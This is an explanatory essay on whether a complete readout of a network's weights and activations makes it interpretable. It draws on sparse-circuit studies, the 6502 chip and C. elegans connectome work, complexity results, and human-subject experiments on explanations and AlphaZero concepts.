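In one of the tasks, the model has to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 9 connections and 12 nodes, by a definition of "node" that also counts some other internal values. One node responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first node to find the opening mark and copies the second node's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A person can read this circuit's activations one at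 a time, as in the XOR network, although nobody designed the circuit.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that very long lists, which were outside the original task, would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

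Other circuits may be less reliable. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models and also found that they usually had smaller circuits. But the method of removing nodes could produce a circuit even for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Drori also found a node that recognised questions in the reduced network but not in the complete one. Setting the removed nodes to zero instead of their average may have made these problems worse. Drori blames the removal method and does not reject sparse training.

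Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time in the complete network. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight affects predictions, and they tested the rule on new text. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model affects predictions at the words "import" and "from".

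| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they may have missed weights with a more abstract role. They also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. The comparison still suggests that training affects how much of a network people can interpret, since anyone with the files can see every weight in all four models.

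Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect them to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some nodes still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day. They think more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

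## What complete records have and have not yielded

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether a complete record of a computer chip is enough for neuroscientists to work out how the chip functions. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its operations. The team's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

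The chip is a good test because engineers already know how it works, and computer science students learn this as undergraduates. The processor reads an instruction from memory, such as "add the contents of register A to the contents of register B" (a register is a small store for one number). A decoder then switches on the parts of the chip that the instruction needs, an adder produces the sum, and the processor stores it. The adder consists of simple logic circuits, each made of a few transistors.

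### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often study damaged brains to find out what each part does. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture.

| Effect of disabling a single transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
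| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of them are specialised for Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor helps the adder carry a 1 into the fourth binary digit, and Donkey Kong needs that carry when it starts but the other two games don't. Breaking the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong among the three games, but it would also stop a payroll program that needed the same carry.

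Switching off h2 in the three-node network was much more informative than damaging the chip, because the test covered all four possible inputs and only "both on" gave a different result. The chip was tested on three games, which are a tiny and arbitrary sample of what a processor can do. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the damage if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation throughout.

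Jonas and Kording's other methods also found patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. Anyone who names a network's node after the inputs that activate it similarly risks mistaking a correlation for the node's function. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the researchers could tell only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with.

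Jonas and Kording agree with the objection that the methods were at fault, not the data. They conclude that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggest methods that look for parts within parts, and point out that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for one.

The 6502 example supports only a weak form of the superinterpretability claim. The record contained what a reader needed, since an engineer could find the adder in it. But the neuroscientist had the same record and didn't understand the chip, so understanding it must take more than the record. Trained networks are also a harder case, because people designed the 6502 from named parts, and nobody can be sure that a trained network contains anything like an adder.

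### A worm with a wiring diagram

Biologists came close to a complete record of an animal's nervous system much earlier. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite, its usual form, has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, showing about 5,000 chemical synapses (contacts where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next) and 600 direct electrical contacts. The work took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the work, so they traced neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. They pieced the map together from five worms.

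Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well such a map predicts the way signals travel. They used 113 worms genetically modified so that a pulse of light could activate a chosen neuron and active neurons would glow. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head of an immobilised worm and watched the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of these pairs had a functional connection, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, directly or through others.

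They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram, with estimates of which connections excite a neuron and which inhibit it. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But the predicted response sizes scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

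This is partly because neurons also release substances that reach other neurons without crossing a synapse, and a map of synapses doesn't show this signalling. In mutant worms that lack one main form of it, neural activity matched the wiring diagram better, though still not well. Some of these signals act in less than a second, so they are not just a slow background influence.

A supporter of the superinterpretability claim can fairly say that the worm's wiring diagram was never a full readout. It is like a drawing of a neural network that shows which nodes connect but leaves out the weights. Changing a single weight made the three-node network compute a different function, and a drawing without weights would not show the change. The worm is therefore weak evidence about whether complete values explain a system, but it shows how easily people can mistake a complete record of one kind of information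 for a complete record of the system.

### The worm in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues reported in late 2025 that nobody had yet recorded even 90% of the worm's neurons at the same time. One of the larger studies recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that set out in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, could reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to find its way by smell and temperature. BAAIWorm, a more recent model, also produces the worm's zigzag movement towards food. Zanichelli and colleagues call working out function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge".

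Papers from 2026 describe much the same situation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved. The review *Connectomes* says a simulation based on a wiring diagram is a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain, because modellers have to assume each connection's strength and how the neurons behave.

Realistic movement is not good evidence that a model has the biology right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated network with the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but worms have no legs, and Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless".

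Some recent work on the worm has produced statements that a person can use. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that control movement. Without a stimulus, the neurons for crawling forward settle at higher values than those for reversing, so the network is biased toward forward movement. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of only some of its neurons.

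Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, looks for a short description of the whole system by assuming that the strongest route between two neurons matters most. Suppose a signal can take one route through connections with strengths of 3 and 4, or another through connections with strengths of 5 and 1. The method adds the strengths along each route, which gives 7 and 6, and keeps only the 7. This reduces each of five signalling networks in the worm to a few dominant feedback loops. Some match circuits that biologists already knew, and others are candidates for new experiments.

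### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

The record of an artificial network has none of the gaps in the worm's record. Even so, Lillicrap and Kording wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that nobody they knew felt they understood how a trained image classifier or Go program works. The code that trains such a network can be less than 100 lines long, and people understand it far better than the millions of weights that training produces. Lillicrap and Kording think human understanding requires a compact description, and they doubt that every network has one.

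Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short set of rules is known for Go, which has 10 to the power of 1,600 games even counting only the fairly likely ones, at a rough guess of 800 moves with 100 options each. Advice that ruled out half of all games would be valuable in tic-tac-toe, where 18 such halvings leave a single game, but Go would need more than 5,300. Lillicrap and Kording expect that a Go player who had learned any small number of rules would still have a lot to learn from the rest.

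The number of possible Go games doesn't by itself prove that Go can't be reduced to a short set of instructions. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of a million, and whoever takes the last match wins. The number of possible games is enormous, but the whole strategy is to leave a multiple of four whenever possible. Better evidence is that people have long written instruction books about Go and, as Lillicrap and Kording note, have largely failed to distil the game into them.

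Lillicrap and Kording's more general argument is about the world that networks learn from. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of this follows from a principle, so people have to learn it piece by piece. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object, or answers questions about them, must store a great many such facts. Lillicrap and Kording write that researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and that people still couldn't read the smaller versions. Even simple networks for handwritten digits, they write, were hard to compress into a readable form.

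Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. That works because the molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell may be unique, and its connections can reflect events from years ago. The same is true of a trained network's weights, so they recommend studying how brains and networks learn. In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador are hopeful about a similar approach. They suggest researchers may be able to work out a brain's design by asking how a genome, far too small to list every connection, could specify it.

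The argument from balloons is strong against anyone who hopes for a one-page description that could replace a network, but weaker against someone who wants to know how the network works or why it gave a particular answer. Nobody can reduce a large encyclopaedia to a page, but a page is enough to explain alphabetical order and cross-references, and a reader can then find out why it gives a certain date for a battle. A network might similarly store an enormous number of facts and retrieve them by a fairly simple method. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this, saying that people may one day find a useful intermediate language for trained networks. They also consider it possible that no human will ever understand such a network, or that only a more capable AI system could.

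### Shorter than the full list

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay addresses this doubt in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022). She agrees that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of every trained network. But she thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a complete list of the network's weights and activations, and she expects the same of the brain.

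She is certainly right about the digit classifier in a literal sense. The scale of each hidden node is arbitrary, so one can rescale the node to make one of its incoming weights 1 or −1, and then leave the size of that weight out of the list. Doing this for all 128 nodes saves 128 numbers and loses nothing. But the other 101,642 parameters are no easier to read, so the disagreement with Lillicrap and Kording is about how much shorter a description can get before it stops being accurate.

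Lindsay's answer is to test methods on artificial networks. She prefers these networks to the microprocessor because they are more like brains and because nobody knows in advance how they work. Researchers who already know that a chip contains a clock may credit a method with finding it when they found it largely through their own knowledge.

Lindsay describes, for example, a network that has to recognise handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. A researcher could look for patterns of activity that depend on the digit and others that depend only on the noise. If a method finds two clearly separate groups, they suggest an explanation, but it could still be wrong. The researcher should therefore remove the noise patterns from the network's activity and see whether the network gets more digits right. Lindsay would put the method in her highest category, for insights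 that an experiment has confirmed, only if the network improves. Experiments like this are quick and easy because anyone with access to a network can edit its activations.

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagined that neuroscientists could record everything they wanted to. They pointed out that researchers already had such complete records for artificial networks, including their whole training history, but wrote that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us".

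Gao and Ganguli borrow from the physicist Richard Feynman the idea that a person understands a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For instance, engineers can say a lot about how water will flow through a pipe without calculating the flow numerically each time. If running a detailed simulation were the only way to predict what a brain does, Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood it.

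Someone who knows that the three-node network responds to "exactly one input on" passes this test, because they can predict its output for any on/off input without adding anything up. The clerk at the sorting office fails it, since each new image means another eighteen days of arithmetic. A person can pass the test for some questions but not others. Gao and Ganguli mention that researchers could already make general statements about deep networks without running them, such as how adding layers increases the complexity of what a network can compute. Such statements apply to a whole class of networks, so they would not help the clerk with the parcel.

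They also doubt that understanding requires every value. In many experiments, the activity of hundreds of neurons follows a much smaller number of shared patterns. Their theory predicts that, for simple tasks, recordings from a modest number of neurons can recover these patterns accurately, and data from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported this prediction. A full readout may therefore contain far more than a person needs and still lack the description that would make it useful.

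### Questions that are hard to compute

For some questions, it is difficult even for a computer to find the answer in the readout, and computer scientists have studied how difficult. This matters because a supporter of the superinterpretability claim might argue that a computer can search the numbers so that people don't have to read them.

The sender of the lost parcel could ask whether changing a few pixels would have made the network answer 1. In a simplified version, each input is either on or off, and the question is whether changing at most k of them can change the network's answer. This is easy to determine for a single node that answers "yes" when its sum is above zero. Suppose all five inputs are on, the weights are 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the bias is −6, so the sum is 6. Turning off the input with the largest weight leaves 1, and then turning off the next largest leaves −3. The smallest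 number of changes that flips the answer is therefore two.

When a network has hidden nodes, nobody can simply rank its inputs like this, because the effect of changing one input can depend on another. In the three-node network, turning on the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 if the second is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second is on. A computer could try every combination of changes. For a digit image with 784 black or white pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to change up to five pixels, and a computer testing a billion a second would finish in 41 minutes. For up to ten pixels, it would need more than 700,000 years.

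A better method than trying everything may exist, but *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that this question is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here takes one forward pass with the changed pixels. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Whether such a method exists is the open question of whether P equals NP. Even a proof that none exists would not show that the hardest cases take exponential time.

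Guy Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. One such property is that making any or all of an image's pixels slightly lighter or darker cannot change the network's answer from 7 to 1. The difficulty comes from the ReLU rule, which treats positive and negative sums differently. If someone knew which of the 128 hidden nodes had positive sums, the calculation would be linear, and a computer could check the property quickly. But there are 2 to the power of 128 combinations of positive and negative sums, a number with 39 digits.

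Restricting the question to realistic images doesn't make it easy. The sender cares about other ways of writing a 1, not about ten stray dots, so a useful search should ignore changes that don't look like handwriting, which requires a test for what does. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain* that if this test is a network with hidden layers, it can make the search hard even when the classifier is simple.

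Finding circuits raises similar problems. A researcher might want the smallest group of nodes that can produce a certain behaviour without the others. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many questions of this sort and found that a large number are intractable in general, which means that no fast method works for all networks unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported a proof that one such task is hard even to approximate. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that finding one kind of smallest circuit is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and that some approximations are no easier.

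These results assume that the researcher already has every value, so more data would not remove the difficulty. But they concern the worst case. Computer scientists typically prove that a question is hard by showing how to build a network whose weights encode a difficult logic puzzle, so that answering the question would solve the puzzle. A network trained on handwritten digits need not resemble one built this way.

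In the example of the slightly lighter or darker pixels, most hidden nodes may have sums too far from zero for such small changes to switch them on or off. If only ten of the 128 nodes could switch, a computer would have to check at most 1,024 combinations instead of a 39-digit number of them. Researchers have also found useful circuits in trained language models, including the one for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, using methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest ones. The proofs cover only what could happen in general, so people have to study trained networks to find out how often they are easy in this way.

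## Human concepts and what people do with a model's numbers

Somebody has to be able to use what a computer finds in a readout, even when the computer can search it quickly. People who deny that full visibility is interpretability often start from this point, and their argument also has four steps.

1. An explanation for a person must use terms that the person can reason with.
2. People can reason with only a few concepts at a time.
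3. Pixel values and activations are not concepts of this kind.
4. So a full readout is not an explanation for a person.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe a model's state as a point in a space with a direction for each input feature and each activation. In their account, people think in a different space, whose directions are concepts such as "striped" or "curly", and nobody has a complete list of these concepts. Interpreting a model means translating from its space into the human one. They accept that a translation will miss some of what the model does and won't cover every human concept.

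An explanation for a person almost certainly has to use terms the person can reason with. Claims about how many concepts people can handle, and about what counts as a concept, are less obvious, and researchers have tested both in experiments.

### A few chunks at a time

According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, the psychologist George Miller noted in 1956 that people can tell apart about six or seven categories and can immediately recall about as many items. He cautiously asked whether the match was more than a coincidence. Nelson Cowan later put the central limit on working memory at about four items. People recall about three items when experimenters keep them from silently repeating a list, and *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that this holds for both single words and well-learned word pairs.

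Psychologists call such an item a chunk, and a chunk can contain a lot. The digits 3652460 are seven items to someone who sees only digits, but three to someone who notices the days in a year (365), the hours in a day (24) and the minutes in an hour (60).

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied chunks by having a master, an intermediate player and a novice look at each chess position for five seconds and rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the intermediate player about 8 and the novice about 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only about three or four correctly. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even with random positions. But most of the master's advantage came from having seen thousands of patterns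 before, such as a castled king behind its pawns, rather than from a better memory for pieces.

The digit classifier's 128 hidden activations look random to the clerk at the sorting office, who has never learned any of the patterns they may well contain.

These experiments test what people can hold in mind for a few seconds, and a supporter of the superinterpretability claim can point out that the clerk has paper. Paper helps with storage. It also let the clerk sort the hidden nodes by how much each contributed to the 7, and two nodes mattered most. But the sorting helped because it left only two things to think about. Memory research supports the claim that people need a few chunks at a time, but it doesn't establish how much can go into each chunk or how people behave when they have a model in front of them.

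### Apartment prices with the model in view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which adds a fixed number of dollars for each square foot, each bathroom and so on. The model had either two inputs or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants could see the model's internals, meaning the dollar amount for each input, while others saw only the inputs and the result. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

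The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the internals of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw the internals of the eight-input model were worst, behind even the people who saw no internals.

The researchers measured trust by how closely people's price estimates followed the model's. By this measure, they found no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one, although people said they had slightly more confidence in the visible model. On average, people's estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's.

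The test of error detection used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, far too much for a one-bedroom home. People who could see the model's internals corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screen. The second experiment had the same result with 750 new participants, who saw prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

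Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people had to estimate every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible internals disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits information overload, though the warning may simply have told people where the mistake was.

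The participants were members of the public working online with one kind of model, and engineers might behave differently. The researchers, for example, invented the one-bedroom apartment after looking at the model's internals and noticing that it put a very high value on bathrooms. Seeing the internals helped the researchers look for a weakness but hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment.

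Everyone has a word for each of the eight inputs, so unfamiliar concepts can't explain the trouble people had with the larger model. Supporters of the superinterpretability claim have to explain why eight visible numbers were already too many. The critics have a problem too, because putting everything into familiar terms did not make the model easy to use.

### Heatmaps and lists of concepts

Researchers often present a pixel-level account of an image classifier as a heatmap, which marks the pixels that most affect the output. Kim and colleagues tested whether people can use heatmaps to answer a simple question about a network.

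Researchers trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures that had a caption written at the bottom, sometimes with the wrong word. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and checked whether the network still got the answers right. They then showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

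Kim and colleagues also calculated a score for how strongly each concept, "picture" or "caption", influenced the network, and these scores closely matched the results of removing the captions. The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps can fail to answer a question people care about, but it did not test whether people do better with concepts, because the participants never saw the scores.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave people explanations made of concepts. The network recognises scenes, and an explanation of "bedroom" might add 4.2 points for a bed and subtract 1.5 for a coffee table, with scores for up to dozens of objects. The 125 participants ticked the objects they could see in a picture, then chose which of four scenes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of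 the list.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the groups with concepts, the objects a person ticked determined each scene's points, and a prediction counts as correct if the network chose the scene with the most points.

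Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when explanations used more concepts, people took longer and missed more of what was in the picture. They recommend a limit of 32 concepts, while some existing methods use hundreds. They base this limit mainly on people's stated preferences, since 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. People's predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16, so the experiment did not identify a number of concepts beyond which people stop understanding the explanation.

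Concepts were hardly better than example pictures, which took less time. This is the more awkward result for the critics, because "bed" and "coffee table" are the sort of terms they ask for. Translating a network's numbers into such terms may be necessary, but people still have to use the translation.

### Pointing at what a feature responds to

The most direct test of whether a network's internal values can mean something to people is to show them examples and see whether they grasp the meaning. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues did this with six image models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), analysing 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the models had learned from labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many tasks.

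Because so many single nodes are polysemantic, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find patterns of activation across many nodes. They chose the patterns that mattered most to a model's answers. For each pattern, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated it, with heatmaps showing where, and one image that the researchers had generated to activate it. The participant then clicked on the place in a new picture where the pattern should appear. Other participants described the pattern in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

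| Model | Training | Score for clicking in the right place (chance = 50) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 3.68 |

All the scores are well above chance, so people can learn from a handful of examples what part of a network responds to. But the four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the model of the same size trained with labels. People were most confident about DINOv2, though their clicks were least accurate for that model.

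People understood a model's patterns better when the patterns were more concentrated. They can point at a pattern that appears in one small part of a picture, such as a wheel, but not at one spread across the whole scene. The model's performance on tasks such as classifying pictures did not predict how well people understood its patterns. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six models.

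Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in older experiments, in which people had to choose which of two pictures activated a node. When the researchers replaced the helpful examples with pictures that gave almost no information about the node, people shown one network still chose correctly 60% of the time. They could apparently rule out the wrong picture without knowing what the node responded to. Asking people to click on a place or write a description makes it harder to succeed by elimination.

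### Numbers that experts can read

Numbers can be concepts, and experts reason with them all the time. Suppose a patient's blood has an acidity (pH) of 7.26, a carbon dioxide pressure of 60 and a bicarbonate level of 26. The blood is too acidic, since its pH should be about 7.4. The carbon dioxide is well above its usual value of about 40, while the bicarbonate is close to normal. A doctor can tell from these three numbers that the patient is probably not breathing out enough carbon dioxide, because the doctor knows what each one measures, what is normal and how they depend on one another.

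People can also learn concepts that mean nothing to them at first but later make a rule easier to think about. For example, applying the rule that turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y) ten times to (3, 1) is tedious by hand. A student of linear algebra learns to look for eigenvectors, which here are pairs that the rule only multiplies by a number. This rule triples (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Since (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + (1, −1), ten steps multiply the first part by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and leave the second part alone, which gives (118,099, 118,097). The student can also see without calculating that the two numbers will always differ by 2.

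Radiology is closer to the digit classifier, because a digital X-ray is a grid of pixel values. A new student sees grey patches where a radiologist sees fluid around a lung, and printing out the brightness of each pixel would not help. The student learns to see the fluid from many labelled examples and from teachers who point out mistakes.

In both cases, someone already had the concept and could teach it, but there may be nobody who can teach a pattern that exists only inside a network.

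### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

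The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the moves it preferred with those along the moves it rejected, and searched for patterns that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped patterns that human games accounted for just as well as AlphaZero's games. For each remaining concept, they picked chess positions that illustrated it.

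One concept involved a bishop move that lures a black pawn forward before the bishop retreats. The grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's would end up. That is a natural move, but it doesn't draw the pawn forward. With the pawn out of place, Black's king is weaker, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the detour, the same sacrifice would lose. Players learn early not to make such trades, because a queen is worth about nine points and a knight and a bishop together only about six.

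Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The four grandmasters together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

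Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, since the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves, although people at this level do that anyway. But the scores may also understate what they learned. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

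If the result holds up, it shows that people can learn at least some of a machine's concepts. But it gives little support to the superinterpretability claim, because the grandmasters never looked at the activations. The researchers used the activations to choose positions, and the players learned from the positions and moves. They could draw on years of studying chess, whereas a beginner might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

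### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, since existing words come with existing ideas. Kim had begun to argue for a shared language between people and machines in 2022. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) developed this into a proposal that people coin words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines have not learned.

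A useful word leaves out a lot of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one particular table, because people would rarely need it. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete account of a network's calculation to a word that specific. A word like "thing" has the opposite problem, since it conveys almost nothing because it applies to everything.

They tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, using pairs of answers in which one fitted the intended meaning and the other did not. Anyone could then use the word in an ordinary request.

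One new word, which stood for variety, made Gemma's answers much more varied when researchers repeatedly asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. Another new word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length.

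Those two words stand for human concepts, so they let people control the model without telling them how it works. A third word stands for one of the model's own concepts. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers and trained the word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused when asked for one that was extremely "not good", and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The average ratings were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a real but modest difference.

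Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept with existing words, which is an obvious objection to inventing new ones. They reply that this would be like describing a house in full every time instead of saying "house". The comparison is a convincing argument that new words are convenient, and it fits the research on chunks, since a single word can stand for a long description. But a word is useful only to someone who has learned what it stands for. If the clerk told the sender that the network had detected a "blick" in the handwritten 1, the sender still wouldn't know what it had detected. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and their experiments did not test whether the new words helped anyone understand Gemma.

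New words might also keep people from assuming that a familiar label is accurate. In 2017 OpenAI found a node whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the node responds to whatever people mean by sentiment. An invented word would remind them that they still have to find out what the node responds to, which would also partly address Wentworth's complaint about unchecked labels.

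### What is left of the claim about pixels and activations

The claim that pixel values and activations are not concepts is too strong. People can sometimes think in numbers, as with the doctor's three numbers and the XOR network's h2, which a person can call "both". The grandmasters' results and the clicks on new pictures suggest that a network's internal patterns can become familiar to people.

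The critics can still defend a narrower claim, that most values in the readout of a large network do not correspond to anything the reader can already recognise and reason with, and that reading them does not teach the reader what they correspond to. Whether this is true depends on the person and the time, so it can be true of the clerk but not of a researcher who has spent a month with the same network. The narrower claim is enough to support the critics' conclusion if they also limit that conclusion to people who have only the readout and to networks too large to take in at a glance.

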